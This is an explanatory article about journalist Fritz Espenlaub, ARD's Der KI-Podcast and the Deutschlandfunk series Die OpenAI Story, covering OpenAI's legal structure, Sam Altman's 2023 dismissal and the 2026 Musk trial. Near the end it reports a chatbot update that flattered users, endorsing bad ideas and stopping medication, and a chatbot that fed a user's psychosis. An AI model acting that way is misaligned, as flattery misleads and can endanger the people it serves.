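# Fritz Espenlaub and Der KI-Podcast on OpenAI, Sam Altman and the AI companies

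## The journalist, the two programmes and the company they cover

Fritz Espenlaub is a German radio journalist who covers artificial intelligence for ARD, the network of Germany's regional public broadcasters. He is one of three hosts of *Der KI-Podcast* ("The AI Podcast"), a weekly ARD programme that covers the whole field, from self-driving cars to football predictions. In 2026 he also hosted and co-wrote *Die OpenAI Story*, a six-part documentary series for Deutschlandfunk, the national public talk station. The series is about OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. A compulsory monthly household fee funds public broadcasting in Germany, so neither programme depends on the technology companies for income.

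### Espenlaub's career

Espenlaub is an economist who worked at the OECD in Paris and then trained as a journalist at Bayerischer Rundfunk (BR), Bavaria's public broadcaster, according to a conference biography, Medientage's *Fritz Espenlaub*. His literary agency lists his subjects as politics, society and technology in Marcel Hartges' *Fritz Espenlaub*. In 2024 he was a freelance presenter for BR and the technology magazine 1E9, according to the podcast's show notes from that year, collected in My Podcast Data's *Der KI-Podcast*. His training as an economist is more help in covering the companies' money and incentives than in explaining how their models work.

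In 2025 he hosted *Die Peter Thiel Story*, a podcast series about the German-born investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir. It was a success and led to the OpenAI series, which Deutschlandfunk treats as a second season and advertises as the work of the same makers. The subjects are also linked, since OpenAI listed Thiel among its donors when it announced its founding in December 2015.

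### Der KI-Podcast

Two ARD newsrooms produce the podcast: BR24, BR's news service, and Südwestrundfunk (SWR), the public broadcaster for south-west Germany. A new episode comes out every Tuesday. The feed held 103 episodes at the end of July 2025. Allowing for a long break in the summer of 2024, that puts the start around the middle of 2023, some months after ChatGPT made AI a popular subject. In the last week of July 2025, the podcast ranked fifth among science podcasts and 64th overall in Apple's German charts, according to My Podcast Data.

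Espenlaub hosts the podcast with Gregor Schmalzried and Marie Kilg. Schmalzried is a freelance technology journalist and consultant who also writes for the business magazine *Brand Eins*. Kilg was a product manager for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, before she moved to Deutsche Welle, Germany's international broadcaster, where by August 2024 she was chief AI officer. She is the only host who has worked inside a large technology company. Usually two of the three present an episode, so an episode doesn't necessarily reflect the opinions of all three. Schmalzried and Kilg, for instance, presented the May 2024 episode on whether an AI could kill everyone. Espenlaub and Schmalzried presented the one two weeks later on how language models work, which explained the letters of "GPT" one at a time.

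Episodes last roughly 30 to 40 minutes. Each works through a single question in three or four chapters and ends with a regular segment in which the hosts talk about what they have recently done with AI themselves. The editors post chapter times below the audio, along with links to the reporting and research behind the episode. The podcast's stated aim, in translation, is to "separate the facts from the hype". This is harder than it sounds, because companies exaggerate the benefits of their products, and both companies and their critics can exaggerate the dangers.

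### Die OpenAI Story

Deutschlandfunk published a trailer on 5 May 2026 and dated the six episodes 19 May, a few minutes after midnight. They are about as long as the podcast's episodes, from just under 34 minutes for the third to a little over 39 for the last. Austria's public broadcaster, ORF, aired the first episode on its cultural station Ö1 on the morning of 10 August 2026, in the documentary slot *Radiokolleg*. The programme page, ORF's *Die OpenAI-Story (1)* (2026), has the fullest credits. Espenlaub hosts the series and wrote it with Jasmin Körber and Christian Schiffer, Klaus Uhrig produced and directed it, and Wolfgang Pérez did the sound design.

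The two programmes cover the same subject, and some of the same people worked on both. Schiffer was an editor on *Der KI-Podcast* in 2024 while also running BR24's desk for internet and digital affairs. In June of that year, he co-hosted a live episode with Espenlaub. Schmalzried and Kilg are not credited on *Die OpenAI Story*, so nothing in it should be taken as their view.

The episodes follow the company roughly in order of time:

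1. *Der große Verkäufer* ("The Great Salesman") deals with the founding of OpenAI in 2015 and the recruiting of its first researchers.
2. *Der Frankenstein-Moment* (2026), by Espenlaub, Körber and colleagues, is about a machine that could suddenly do things nobody had taught it, and about the computing power and money the technology went on to swallow.
3. *Der ChatGPT-Moment* (2026), by the same four makers, covers the launch of the chatbot and the alarm at Google.
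4. *Der Blip* (2026), also theirs, takes the weekend in November 2023 when the board dismissed Altman and he came back.
5. Deutschlandfunk's *Her* (2026) turns to the chatbot's human-sounding voice and to the film that gave the episode its title.
6. *Rote Linien* (2026) ("Red Lines"), again by Espenlaub, Körber and colleagues, moves to OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, its model Claude Mythos and the question of democratic control.

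The thesis of *Die OpenAI Story* is explicit in its publicity. In the trailer text, Espenlaub, Körber and colleagues (2026) promise a story of great visions, gigantic egos, "the betrayal of ideals and loss of control" (translated). Deutschlandfunk's series page for *Die OpenAI Story* describes an unleashed technology and "the man who shaped it" (translated). This focus on one man suits radio, because listeners can follow a person more easily than a shareholder agreement. But it also encourages them to attribute the company's changes of course to its chief executive's character, when some of those changes can be explained by OpenAI's finances and legal form, which would have put pressure on anyone in the job.

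According to the summary on ORF's page, Altman decided that AI was too dangerous to leave to Google and set up OpenAI with Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Both men were central, but the founding group was larger. It included Greg Brockman, later OpenAI's president, and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, who led the scientific work and sat on the board that dismissed Altman eight years later.

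### What the published descriptions can show

Most of what the two programmes have published in writing consists of a few sentences on each episode, plus chapter times and links for the podcast. These texts show which cases the makers picked, which accusation or question they put first and what they had been reading. The arguments, qualifications and answers are in the audio, and descriptions meant to attract listeners will be blunter than the programmes themselves.

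The notes for the podcast episode on AI and human extinction, for example, list a chapter starting at 21:40 on whether the threat is a "real danger or crankery" (translated from the chapter title). They link to Stephen Hawking's 2014 warning and to an article critical of effective altruism, a movement that has put much money and effort into the risks of advanced AI. So Schmalzried and Kilg had material from both sides, but the notes don't show which side persuaded them.

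Four of the series' six episode descriptions end on a question, such as whether OpenAI's people really were the good guys or whether Altman now had absolute power. These questions don't state a verdict, but their wording can suggest one. When Espenlaub and colleagues ask whether the "self-appointed world-savers" (translated) had long been on the wrong path, few readers will expect the answer to be no. The byline on that description names all four makers, so the sneer, if it is one, is the team's and not Espenlaub's alone.

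### How OpenAI's legal structure works

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, which under American law has no owners. A nonprofit can take in money and pay salaries, but it cannot sell shares or distribute profits, and its board of directors is responsible for its purpose. OpenAI's purpose was to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of humanity. The company defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Donors had no legal right to anything in return and could only hope that the board would spend their money well. Musk gave about $38 million, according to *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026). He left in February 2018, citing a conflict with his role at Tesla, which was developing its own AI.

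Donations did not bring in enough money. The founders had announced pledges of $1 billion, but OpenAI later said the nonprofit received around $130 million in all. The researchers had also found that their models improved as they trained them with more computing power, which they had to buy. The second episode of the series focuses on this need for computers and money in its description, and OpenAI cited the same need in 2019, when it said it would have to invest billions of dollars in the coming years.

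OpenAI responded in March 2019 by creating a subsidiary that could make a profit. Investors could put money into it and employees could hold stakes, but the nonprofit kept control and capped investors' returns. In the first round, the cap was 100 times the original investment, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have earned $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. The cap was loose by the standards of ordinary investing and would have limited returns only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history. The founders said they thought this possible, and they intended the cap to send most of such a fortune to the public.

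Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later and committed far more in January 2023, $10 billion according to press reports. In return it got a share of future profits and a licence to use OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI's models ran on Microsoft's computers. It did not get a seat on the nonprofit's board or a vote on who ran the company. The licence excluded AGI, and the board would decide when OpenAI had reached it.

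Under this arrangement, OpenAI's directors had to put the mission first, whereas directors of an ordinary company look after its shareholders' interests. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (a fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest). Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The company advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". On paper, a handful of people with little or no money at stake could dismiss the chief executive of a company worth tens of billions of dollars without asking its investors, and they dismissed him this way in November 2023.

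A duty to humanity is hard to enforce, however, because humanity cannot go to court. In the United States, state attorneys general enforce the duties of charities. For OpenAI, those were the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed changing its structure again, under a plan that would have taken control away from the nonprofit. After talks with both offices, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, and it completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

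The business is now a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, which has ordinary shareholders and a charter that also names a public purpose. Its directors have to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects and the stated purpose. The law does not specify how much weight each should get, and in Delaware only shareholders with a sizeable holding can sue over how the directors balance them. Returns are no longer capped. At the conversion the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. The Foundation will also receive more shares if the company's value grows more than tenfold over fifteen years.

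With a quarter of the shares, the Foundation could not outvote the other owners, so its control rests on a special right to appoint and remove the directors of the business. Delaware's attorney general obtained a condition that, on questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission and not the shareholders' profits. This rule is stronger than the general law on such companies. Its effect depends on the people who apply it, and at the start nearly the same people sat on both boards, which makes it hard to picture one board overruling the other.

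A trial over whether all this amounts to a change of form or the loss of a charity opened in Oakland, California, in the last week of April 2026. Musk, who had founded a competing company, xAI, in 2023, sued OpenAI, claiming that Altman, Brockman and others had enriched themselves by abandoning the nonprofit mission. Legum reports that he asked for $134 billion in damages and a return to the nonprofit structure, and told the jury that his "essentially free funding" had gone to create a for-profit company worth $800 billion. The gap between what Musk gave and what the company is worth proves less than it seems to, because the nonprofit still exists, can still replace the directors, and owns shares worth far more than its donors ever gave. Musk's case is stronger on the ceilings on investors' gains. Under the 2019 rules, the largest gains would have gone to the nonprofit, but since October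 2025 investors have kept theirs in full.

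## The firing and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss the chief executive once, when it fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but it gave in and reinstated him after five days. People at the company came to call those days "the blip", and the fourth episode of *Die OpenAI Story*, *Der Blip*, is named after the phrase.

### From 17 to 21 November

The board had six members. Altman, Brockman (its chairman) and Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked for the company. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. On 16 November Sutskever and the three independent directors voted to dismiss Altman, and they announced it the next day, a Friday. OpenAI (2023) gave as the reason that Altman "was not consistently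 candid in his communications with the board", which had kept the directors from doing their job. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay in his job. He quit that day, and three more people had left by the evening, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

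Murati pressed for Altman's return during her two days in the job, and on 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Shear then threatened to resign too unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to the newsletter article *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On 20 November Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman were joining it to run a new AI research unit, according to the journalism magazine CJR.

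The same day, OpenAI's employees circulated a letter threatening to leave unless Altman came back. More than 700 people signed it, according to the podcast Jawbreaker. The technology journalist Casey Newton, quoted in the blogger asator's *Warum wurde Sam Altman 2024 gefeuert?*, put the share of staff threatening to quit at more than 95 per cent. Murati signed the letter, as did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal four days earlier.

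Late on 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return, and the company made it official on the 29th (Metz, 2023, *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*). Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, took the third seat. Altman did not regain his board seat at first. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman wrote that the company had not lost a single employee or customer.

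### Why the dismissal did not last

Altman and Brockman no longer sat on the board, so even after Sutskever changed sides, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo outvoted him three to one and could legally have kept Altman out. But they could not make 700 people work for them. The company's value lay in its researchers and in models that ran on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft had a licence to the technology whatever the board did. Microsoft's readiness to take in everyone at OpenAI, for which Altman later thanked its managers, made the threat to leave believable. If the staff had gone, the nonprofit would have controlled very little. Many employees also held stakes in the profit-making subsidiary, and these would have lost most of their value along with the company.

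The directors also failed to explain themselves. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a later article from the same newsletter, Murati and other executives told them to give their reasons or resign within 30 minutes, or the whole executive team would quit. The board had accused Altman of a lack of candour but would not give its own staff an example. Altman used this to his advantage with investors. Ronan Farrow, who investigated the affair with Andrew Marantz for the *New Yorker*, said in the WNYC Studios interview *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that Altman told them the board had fired him over something "vaporous".

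The executives and directors also disagreed about OpenAI's mission, according to Sutskever's sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit on 1 October 2025, which is online as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. At a meeting after the dismissal, the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would go against its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. She had a point in law, because the directors' duty was to humanity and the charter did not promise that the company would survive. But it was a hopeless answer to several hundred people about to lose their jobs. Sutskever thought it was wrong in the circumstances, and later testified that he had backed Altman's return to save the company.

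No shareholders had elected OpenAI's directors, so they lacked a source of support that an ordinary board can turn to when it falls out with its chief executive. When the investors sided with Altman, nobody with money backed the directors.

### The accusation in *Der Blip*

In its text for the episode, Deutschlandfunk writes that Altman was accused of "toxic behaviour and constant lies" (translated) but doesn't mention who accused him. The board's published reason was much narrower. It concerned only how candid Altman was with the directors, and a chief executive can fail to be candid by leaving things out, without lying.

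The harsher version comes from what the directors had heard in private. Sutskever had sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Toner said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that two executives had complained to the board of a toxic atmosphere under Altman. So Espenlaub, Körber, Schiffer and Uhrig, who share the byline, had grounds for both parts of the phrase, as long as listeners take it as the view of Altman's accusers. But the public did not hear this accusation during the weekend the episode covers, and most of it came out between six months and two years later.

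The Bloomberg reporter Ellen Huet told the story this way before the German team did, in a June 2024 podcast episode. The blurb in Metacast's *OpenAI Part 5* (2024) advertises secrets, betrayal and an account of Altman's "history of broken promises".

### What the law firm found

OpenAI's own answer to the accusation is a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which Taylor and Summers commissioned in December 2023. The review ended in March 2024 after dozens of interviews and a search of more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published, the lawyers concluded that trust between the old board and Altman had broken down, and that the dismissal did not come from worries about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or what it had told investors and customers. They found that the directors had been entitled to dismiss Altman but that his conduct "did not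 mandate removal", and that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to reply.

After the investigation, Taylor said the board had unanimously found Altman and Brockman to be the right leaders, and Altman regained his seat on the board. Altman told reporters he was glad it was over and complained that "people with an agenda" had leaked information to harm the company. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* reported that he also apologised for a dispute with a former director, which he said he could have handled "with more grace and care".

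The summary is nearly useless, though, for judging whether Altman lied. WilmerHale found that the board's statement of 17 November "accurately recounted" its decision and reasons, which means the directors did dismiss Altman because they thought he had not been candid. The summary contains no finding on whether they were right. OpenAI did not publish the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted at the time, and the two men who oversaw the review had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. The review can fairly be cited against the theory that the board had discovered some secret and dangerous breakthrough, but it doesn't clear Altman of dishonesty.

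### What Sutskever and Toner testified

Sutskever's memo is the most detailed evidence against Altman, but his deposition shows that he had checked little of the large amount of material in it. The independent directors had asked him for screenshots to support what he was telling them, and most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid of leaks. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions with the directors] disappear".

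OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy went through the document with Sutskever. He had written that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he had not asked Lightcap about it. Another passage concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. According to Jawbreaker's notes on a book about the company, Altman had told colleagues that the legal team saw no need for a safety board to review the model, and OpenAI's top lawyer denied having said so. Sutskever had not spoken to the lawyer. He admitted that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had supported or opposed it.

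Altman's defenders can fairly call this hearsay, but Sutskever did not take the accusation back. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no, and added that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The hearsay objection is also weaker for the screenshots than for the stories, since Altman's messages are the same whoever passes them on. Murati is the most important witness here, and she both supplied the evidence and campaigned for Altman's return.

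At the trial in Oakland on 11 May 2026, Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence and had talked with Murati about removing Altman "for a long time", Reuters reported. In his deposition he had called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. Both accounts can be true if he collected material for a year and the directors then voted without checking it, which is roughly what WilmerHale described.

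The jury also saw video testimony from Toner, who said there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour to do with Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). In October 2023 she had published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, praised the competitor Anthropic. He considered this close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and at one point told Altman he would support removing her from the board. Her quarrel with Altman is a reason to be careful with her account, but it is also consistent with that account, because working to remove a critical director is a way of resisting oversight.

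### The *New Yorker* investigation

Farrow and Marantz published their article in April 2026, after reading the internal memos and speaking to more than a hundred people close to Altman. They looked for a single discovery that would explain the firing but didn't find one. Marantz told WNYC Studios that there was instead an accumulation of small things, and Farrow said that most of their sources felt they could not rely on what Altman told them.

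Some of the examples are trivial. Colleagues remembered Altman claiming to be a champion table-tennis player, but he turned out to be one of the worst in the office. He says he was probably joking. Others are serious, such as the allegations that he concealed financial interests and misled directors and executives about safety-testing requirements. A more recent case is easier to check because the announcements were public. On the day OpenAI reaffirmed Microsoft's exclusive right to provide certain models, it also announced a deal with Amazon that, according to Microsoft executives, could not work without violating that right. The companies have since issued calmer statements, and this may prove to be an ordinary contract dispute.

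Altman answered the two reporters' questions at length. He said that he had had some problems of this kind because he wanted to please people, but that he had changed. He argued that his positions had shifted because he needed to adapt to new circumstances. Farrow found this more convincing than the idea that Altman is a schemer. Farrow and Marantz also spent months investigating rumours about Altman's private life, including the claim that he pursues minors, for which they found no evidence. They reported that competitors were spreading such stories, in some cases through intermediaries whom Musk paid. This is a reason to be sceptical of anonymous accusations against Altman in general, but the complaints about his honesty come largely from people who worked for him, several of whom have let themselves be named.

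The evidence supports the claim that several senior people who worked closely with Altman stopped believing what he told them, and two of them have repeated this under oath. It does not support the stronger claim of "constant lies", because few of the alleged lies are proven and some rest on one person's word.

### The trial and its outcome

In his lawsuit, Musk wanted the court to remove Altman from the company's leadership, and his lawyers made Altman's honesty a central subject. Altman took the stand on 12 May 2026 and rejected the testimony against him, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He presented Musk as the one who had wanted sole control. Altman testified that when the co-founders asked what would happen to OpenAI if Musk controlled it and died, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children.

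On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years, and he had filed the lawsuit in 2024. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported it, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called the lawsuit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and said he would appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

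As Goldman (2026) pointed out in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, the jury therefore never reached the question of whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Even a full verdict would not have answered the accusation in *Der Blip* that Altman deceived his directors in 2023, because the jurors would have decided whether the founders misused Musk's donations and broke promises to him, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains. The episodes appeared a few hours after the verdict, almost certainly too late for the makers to take it into account.

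### Does Altman have absolute power?

The description of *Der Blip* ends with the question of whether Altman now has "absolute power" (translated). Legally he doesn't, because the directors of OpenAI Group, the business, can dismiss him, and the OpenAI Foundation can replace them if they refuse. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta because he holds most of its votes, but Altman has no such majority at OpenAI, where the largest holdings belong to Microsoft and the Foundation.

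In practice Altman is much safer from dismissal than he was in 2023. Of the four directors who voted to remove him, only D'Angelo kept a seat after the crisis. In March 2024 the three-member board that took over when Altman returned added him and three people with experience of running or advising large organisations. It also tightened the rules on conflicts of interest and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. The new directors are probably better at their job than the old board and less likely to dismiss anyone in a hurry. But nearly the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the business after the restructuring, so appealing from one board to the other would achieve little. The directors also all know that Altman returned after the old board fired him.

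The investors cannot vote Altman out, but they can refuse to give him more money, and OpenAI needs a lot. In March 2026 it closed a funding round of $122 billion, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, and it had $1.15 trillion in long-term commitments for infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Altman therefore has to keep his investors happy, which limits his power. But this does little for the public, since investors care about their returns and sided with him in 2023.

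The attorneys general of Delaware and California can enforce the Foundation's duties, but they don't choose the chief executive, and they would need evidence of a breach, not just a general distrust of Altman. Musk asked a judge to remove Altman, whom the old board had fired but failed to keep out. Musk lost because he sued too late, so no court has yet decided whether Altman's conduct would justify removing him.

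## OpenAI's promises and its products: from ChatGPT to the talking chatbot

Deutschlandfunk's trailer for *Die OpenAI Story* presents ChatGPT as the start of the company's fall from grace. It says Altman and Musk wanted to develop an AI for the good of humanity, "but then came ChatGPT" (translated). Four of the six episodes trace the series' theme of betrayed ideals and lost control through OpenAI's products. The first goes back to 2015, when the company had no product.

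### The good guys and Google

In its summary of that episode, *Der große Verkäufer*, ORF writes that OpenAI won the most talented people "not with money" but with the mission "we are the good guys" (both translated), and asks whether this was true. OpenAI saw Google, which had bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, as the competitor. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he saw almost no chance of stopping humanity from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first".

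The claim about money is half right. OpenAI's tax filings show that it paid Sutskever $1.9 million in 2016, a very high salary for a charity. But he said he had turned down offers several times as high.

The founders' promise of openness looks worse, because they expected to drop it almost as soon as they had announced it, though it was one of the ideals that attracted their first researchers. In December 2015 they said that OpenAI would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Three weeks later Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the meantime "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

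At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyers also used a 2017 diary in which Brockman had asked himself what would take him to a billion dollars. A diary entry doesn't prove that he acted out of greed, and Musk had wanted control of the company himself. In *Inside Elon Musk and Sam Altman's Battle Over OpenAI* (2026), KQED asked whether anyone in the courtroom "really [had] our best interests at heart".

The second episode, *Der Frankenstein-Moment*, is about a machine that could do things nobody had taught it. OpenAI's GPT-2, from February 2019, fits this description. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in text from the internet, yet it could also summarise articles and translate a little. OpenAI held back the full version for nine months because it feared misuse, and some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, was more than a hundred times as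 large. OpenAI sold access to it in 2020 and gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the underlying model that September.

Two years before ChatGPT, OpenAI already had a profit-making subsidiary, a large investor and a product on sale, so the line "But then came ChatGPT" puts the turning point too late. *Artificial*, The Journal's 2023 podcast series about OpenAI, traced the trouble to an earlier source, the large sums that an "idealistic nonprofit" needed for its language models.

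### The launch of ChatGPT

Deutschlandfunk writes of the launch, in the third episode, that millions of users stormed the servers when it was all "only supposed to be a test run" (translated). This is accurate. OpenAI put ChatGPT online on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", using a version of a model that was already several months old. The simple chat window and public access were new. A million people signed up in five days.

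OpenAI (2025) spent part of an episode of its own podcast discussing the internal debate before ChatGPT's launch and why the chatbot's success surprised the company. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, recalled that Sutskever asked the chatbot ten difficult questions the night before the launch and found about half the answers acceptable.

The launch of ChatGPT was a business decision, though its success was unplanned. ORF calls the launch itself "completely unplanned" (translated), but Kevin Roose reported in the *New York Times* in February 2023 that OpenAI's managers had told staff to get a chatbot out within weeks, partly because they worried that a competitor would release one first. Toner later said that the board learned of the launch from Twitter. Managers who saw it as a minor test may have thought there was nothing to report, but the directors were supposed to decide for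 themselves which releases mattered.

Google already had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but had kept it from the public, partly because it feared that wrong or offensive answers would damage its reputation. In December 2022 its management declared a "code red", an internal emergency, and moved staff to AI products. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost around $100 billion in market value in a day. Microsoft had just put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance".

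The race is strong evidence for the series' thesis, although OpenAI could not have known how Google would react. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had warned against a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Its founders had wanted to keep AI from being left to Google, but their first popular product led Google to release its own chatbot sooner than planned. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" of his own because Google's models had caught up.

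The makers also write that Altman toured the world and "preached responsibility" (translated). In May 2023 he asked the US Senate to require licences for the most capable models. A week later in London, he said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but he soon took this back. *Time* then reported that the company had lobbied EU officials for lighter rules. A company can support regulation and still object to a particular law, but listeners in 2023 mostly heard about the support. Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), in *Lawfare Daily*, discuss how Altman sold OpenAI's products to regulators and world leaders as well as to investors.

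### Do lifelike chatbots sell better?

On 4 June 2024, *Der KI-Podcast* published an episode on whether society should ban artificial people. Espenlaub and Schiffer had recorded it before an audience at TINCON, a Berlin festival on digital culture for young people. According to the show notes collected by My Podcast Data, companies such as OpenAI had realised that more lifelike chatbots bring more hype and more money. This "simple logic" (translated) was probably (*dürfte*) also behind GPT-4o's jokey, "almost flirty" voice. The notes don't attribute this guess to either host.

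OpenAI had presented GPT-4o three weeks earlier. In the older voice mode, one model turned speech into text, a second wrote an answer and a third read it out. With GPT-4 this took more than five seconds on average and lost the speaker's tone of voice. GPT-4o processed sound directly and could answer in about a third of a second. That speed is useful for live translation or for helping blind people, but these uses don't explain the chatbot's flirting, which was a separate choice.

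The notes link to "The Problem With Counterfeit People", which the American philosopher Daniel Dennett published in the *Atlantic* in May 2023. Dennett compared artificial people to counterfeit money, which harms whoever accepts it and, in large enough quantities, destroys trust in all money. He thought conversation works the same way, because people automatically treat anything that talks sensibly as having beliefs and wishes, and even experts can hardly help it. If citizens can no longer tell whom they are dealing with, others can manipulate them on a large scale and undermine the informed consent that democracy depends on.

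Dennett wanted severe penalties for making counterfeit people and for passing them on. He also wanted a technical marker in AI output, like the pattern on banknotes that stops many photocopiers from copying them. The obvious objection is that ChatGPT is labelled and its users know it is a machine, so it is closer to toy money than to a forgery. Dennett's proposal would deal with impostors, but it would do little for someone who falls in love with a chatbot he knows is software.

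Deutschlandfunk's *Die OpenAI Story (5/6): Her* (2026) introduces Dennis, whose chatbot consistently tells him what he wants to hear and so feeds his psychosis, "with fatal consequences" (translated). The German *fatal* usually means "disastrous" and does not necessarily mean that anyone died.

### The voice called Sky

The episode takes its name from the 2013 film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with an operating system voiced by Scarlett Johansson. The podcast's makers call it Altman's favourite film, and he posted the single word "her" on the day of the GPT-4o presentation. A week later Johansson said that Altman had asked her to voice ChatGPT in September 2023 and that she had declined. He had contacted her agent again two days before the presentation. She found one of the voices, called Sky, "eerily similar" to her own, and OpenAI withdrew it.

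OpenAI answered that Sky was the natural voice of another actress, whom it had cast before Altman approached Johansson. The *Washington Post* saw documents and spoke to the actress's agent, and both supported this. The accusation that OpenAI copied Johansson is unproven. But Altman twice tried to hire the film's star and then advertised the resemblance, which fits the podcast's guess about the motive fairly well.

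OpenAI has kept developing human-sounding voices. The August 2026 commentary *Mit GPT Live klingt ChatGPT jetzt wie ein Mensch* describes ChatGPT's newer voice as astonishingly human and recommends that users step back and ask who they are talking to.

### The update that flattered its users

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 was a better test of the motive. It praised almost anything users wrote, including bad business ideas and decisions to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

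Chatbots learn part of their manner from feedback. A program scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI explained afterwards that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to this score, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. Some of the company's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but trial users liked it and OpenAI released it, a decision the company later called "the wrong call".

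Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries later reported in the *New York Times* that users of this version had been more likely to come back every day, and that OpenAI had given this more weight than the testers' doubts. This is the most direct evidence for the podcast's claim, because OpenAI had both the warning and the popularity figure when it made the decision. The company's quick withdrawal of the version and its fairly detailed explanation of the mistake count in its favour.

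Users themselves want the attachment. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that it gave paying customers the old model back within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million users, that comes to about 560,000 people a week. The figure doesn't show how many of them would have been ill anyway.

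OpenAI has a financial incentive to keep people talking, but for a long time it was weaker than the podcast suggests, because a subscriber who chats all night pays the same as one who asks a question a week and costs more to serve. Advertising strengthens this incentive. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About Building a Consumer Tech* covered whether OpenAI should sell advertisements. Altman had called them a last resort in 2024, and the company announced a test of them in January 2026.

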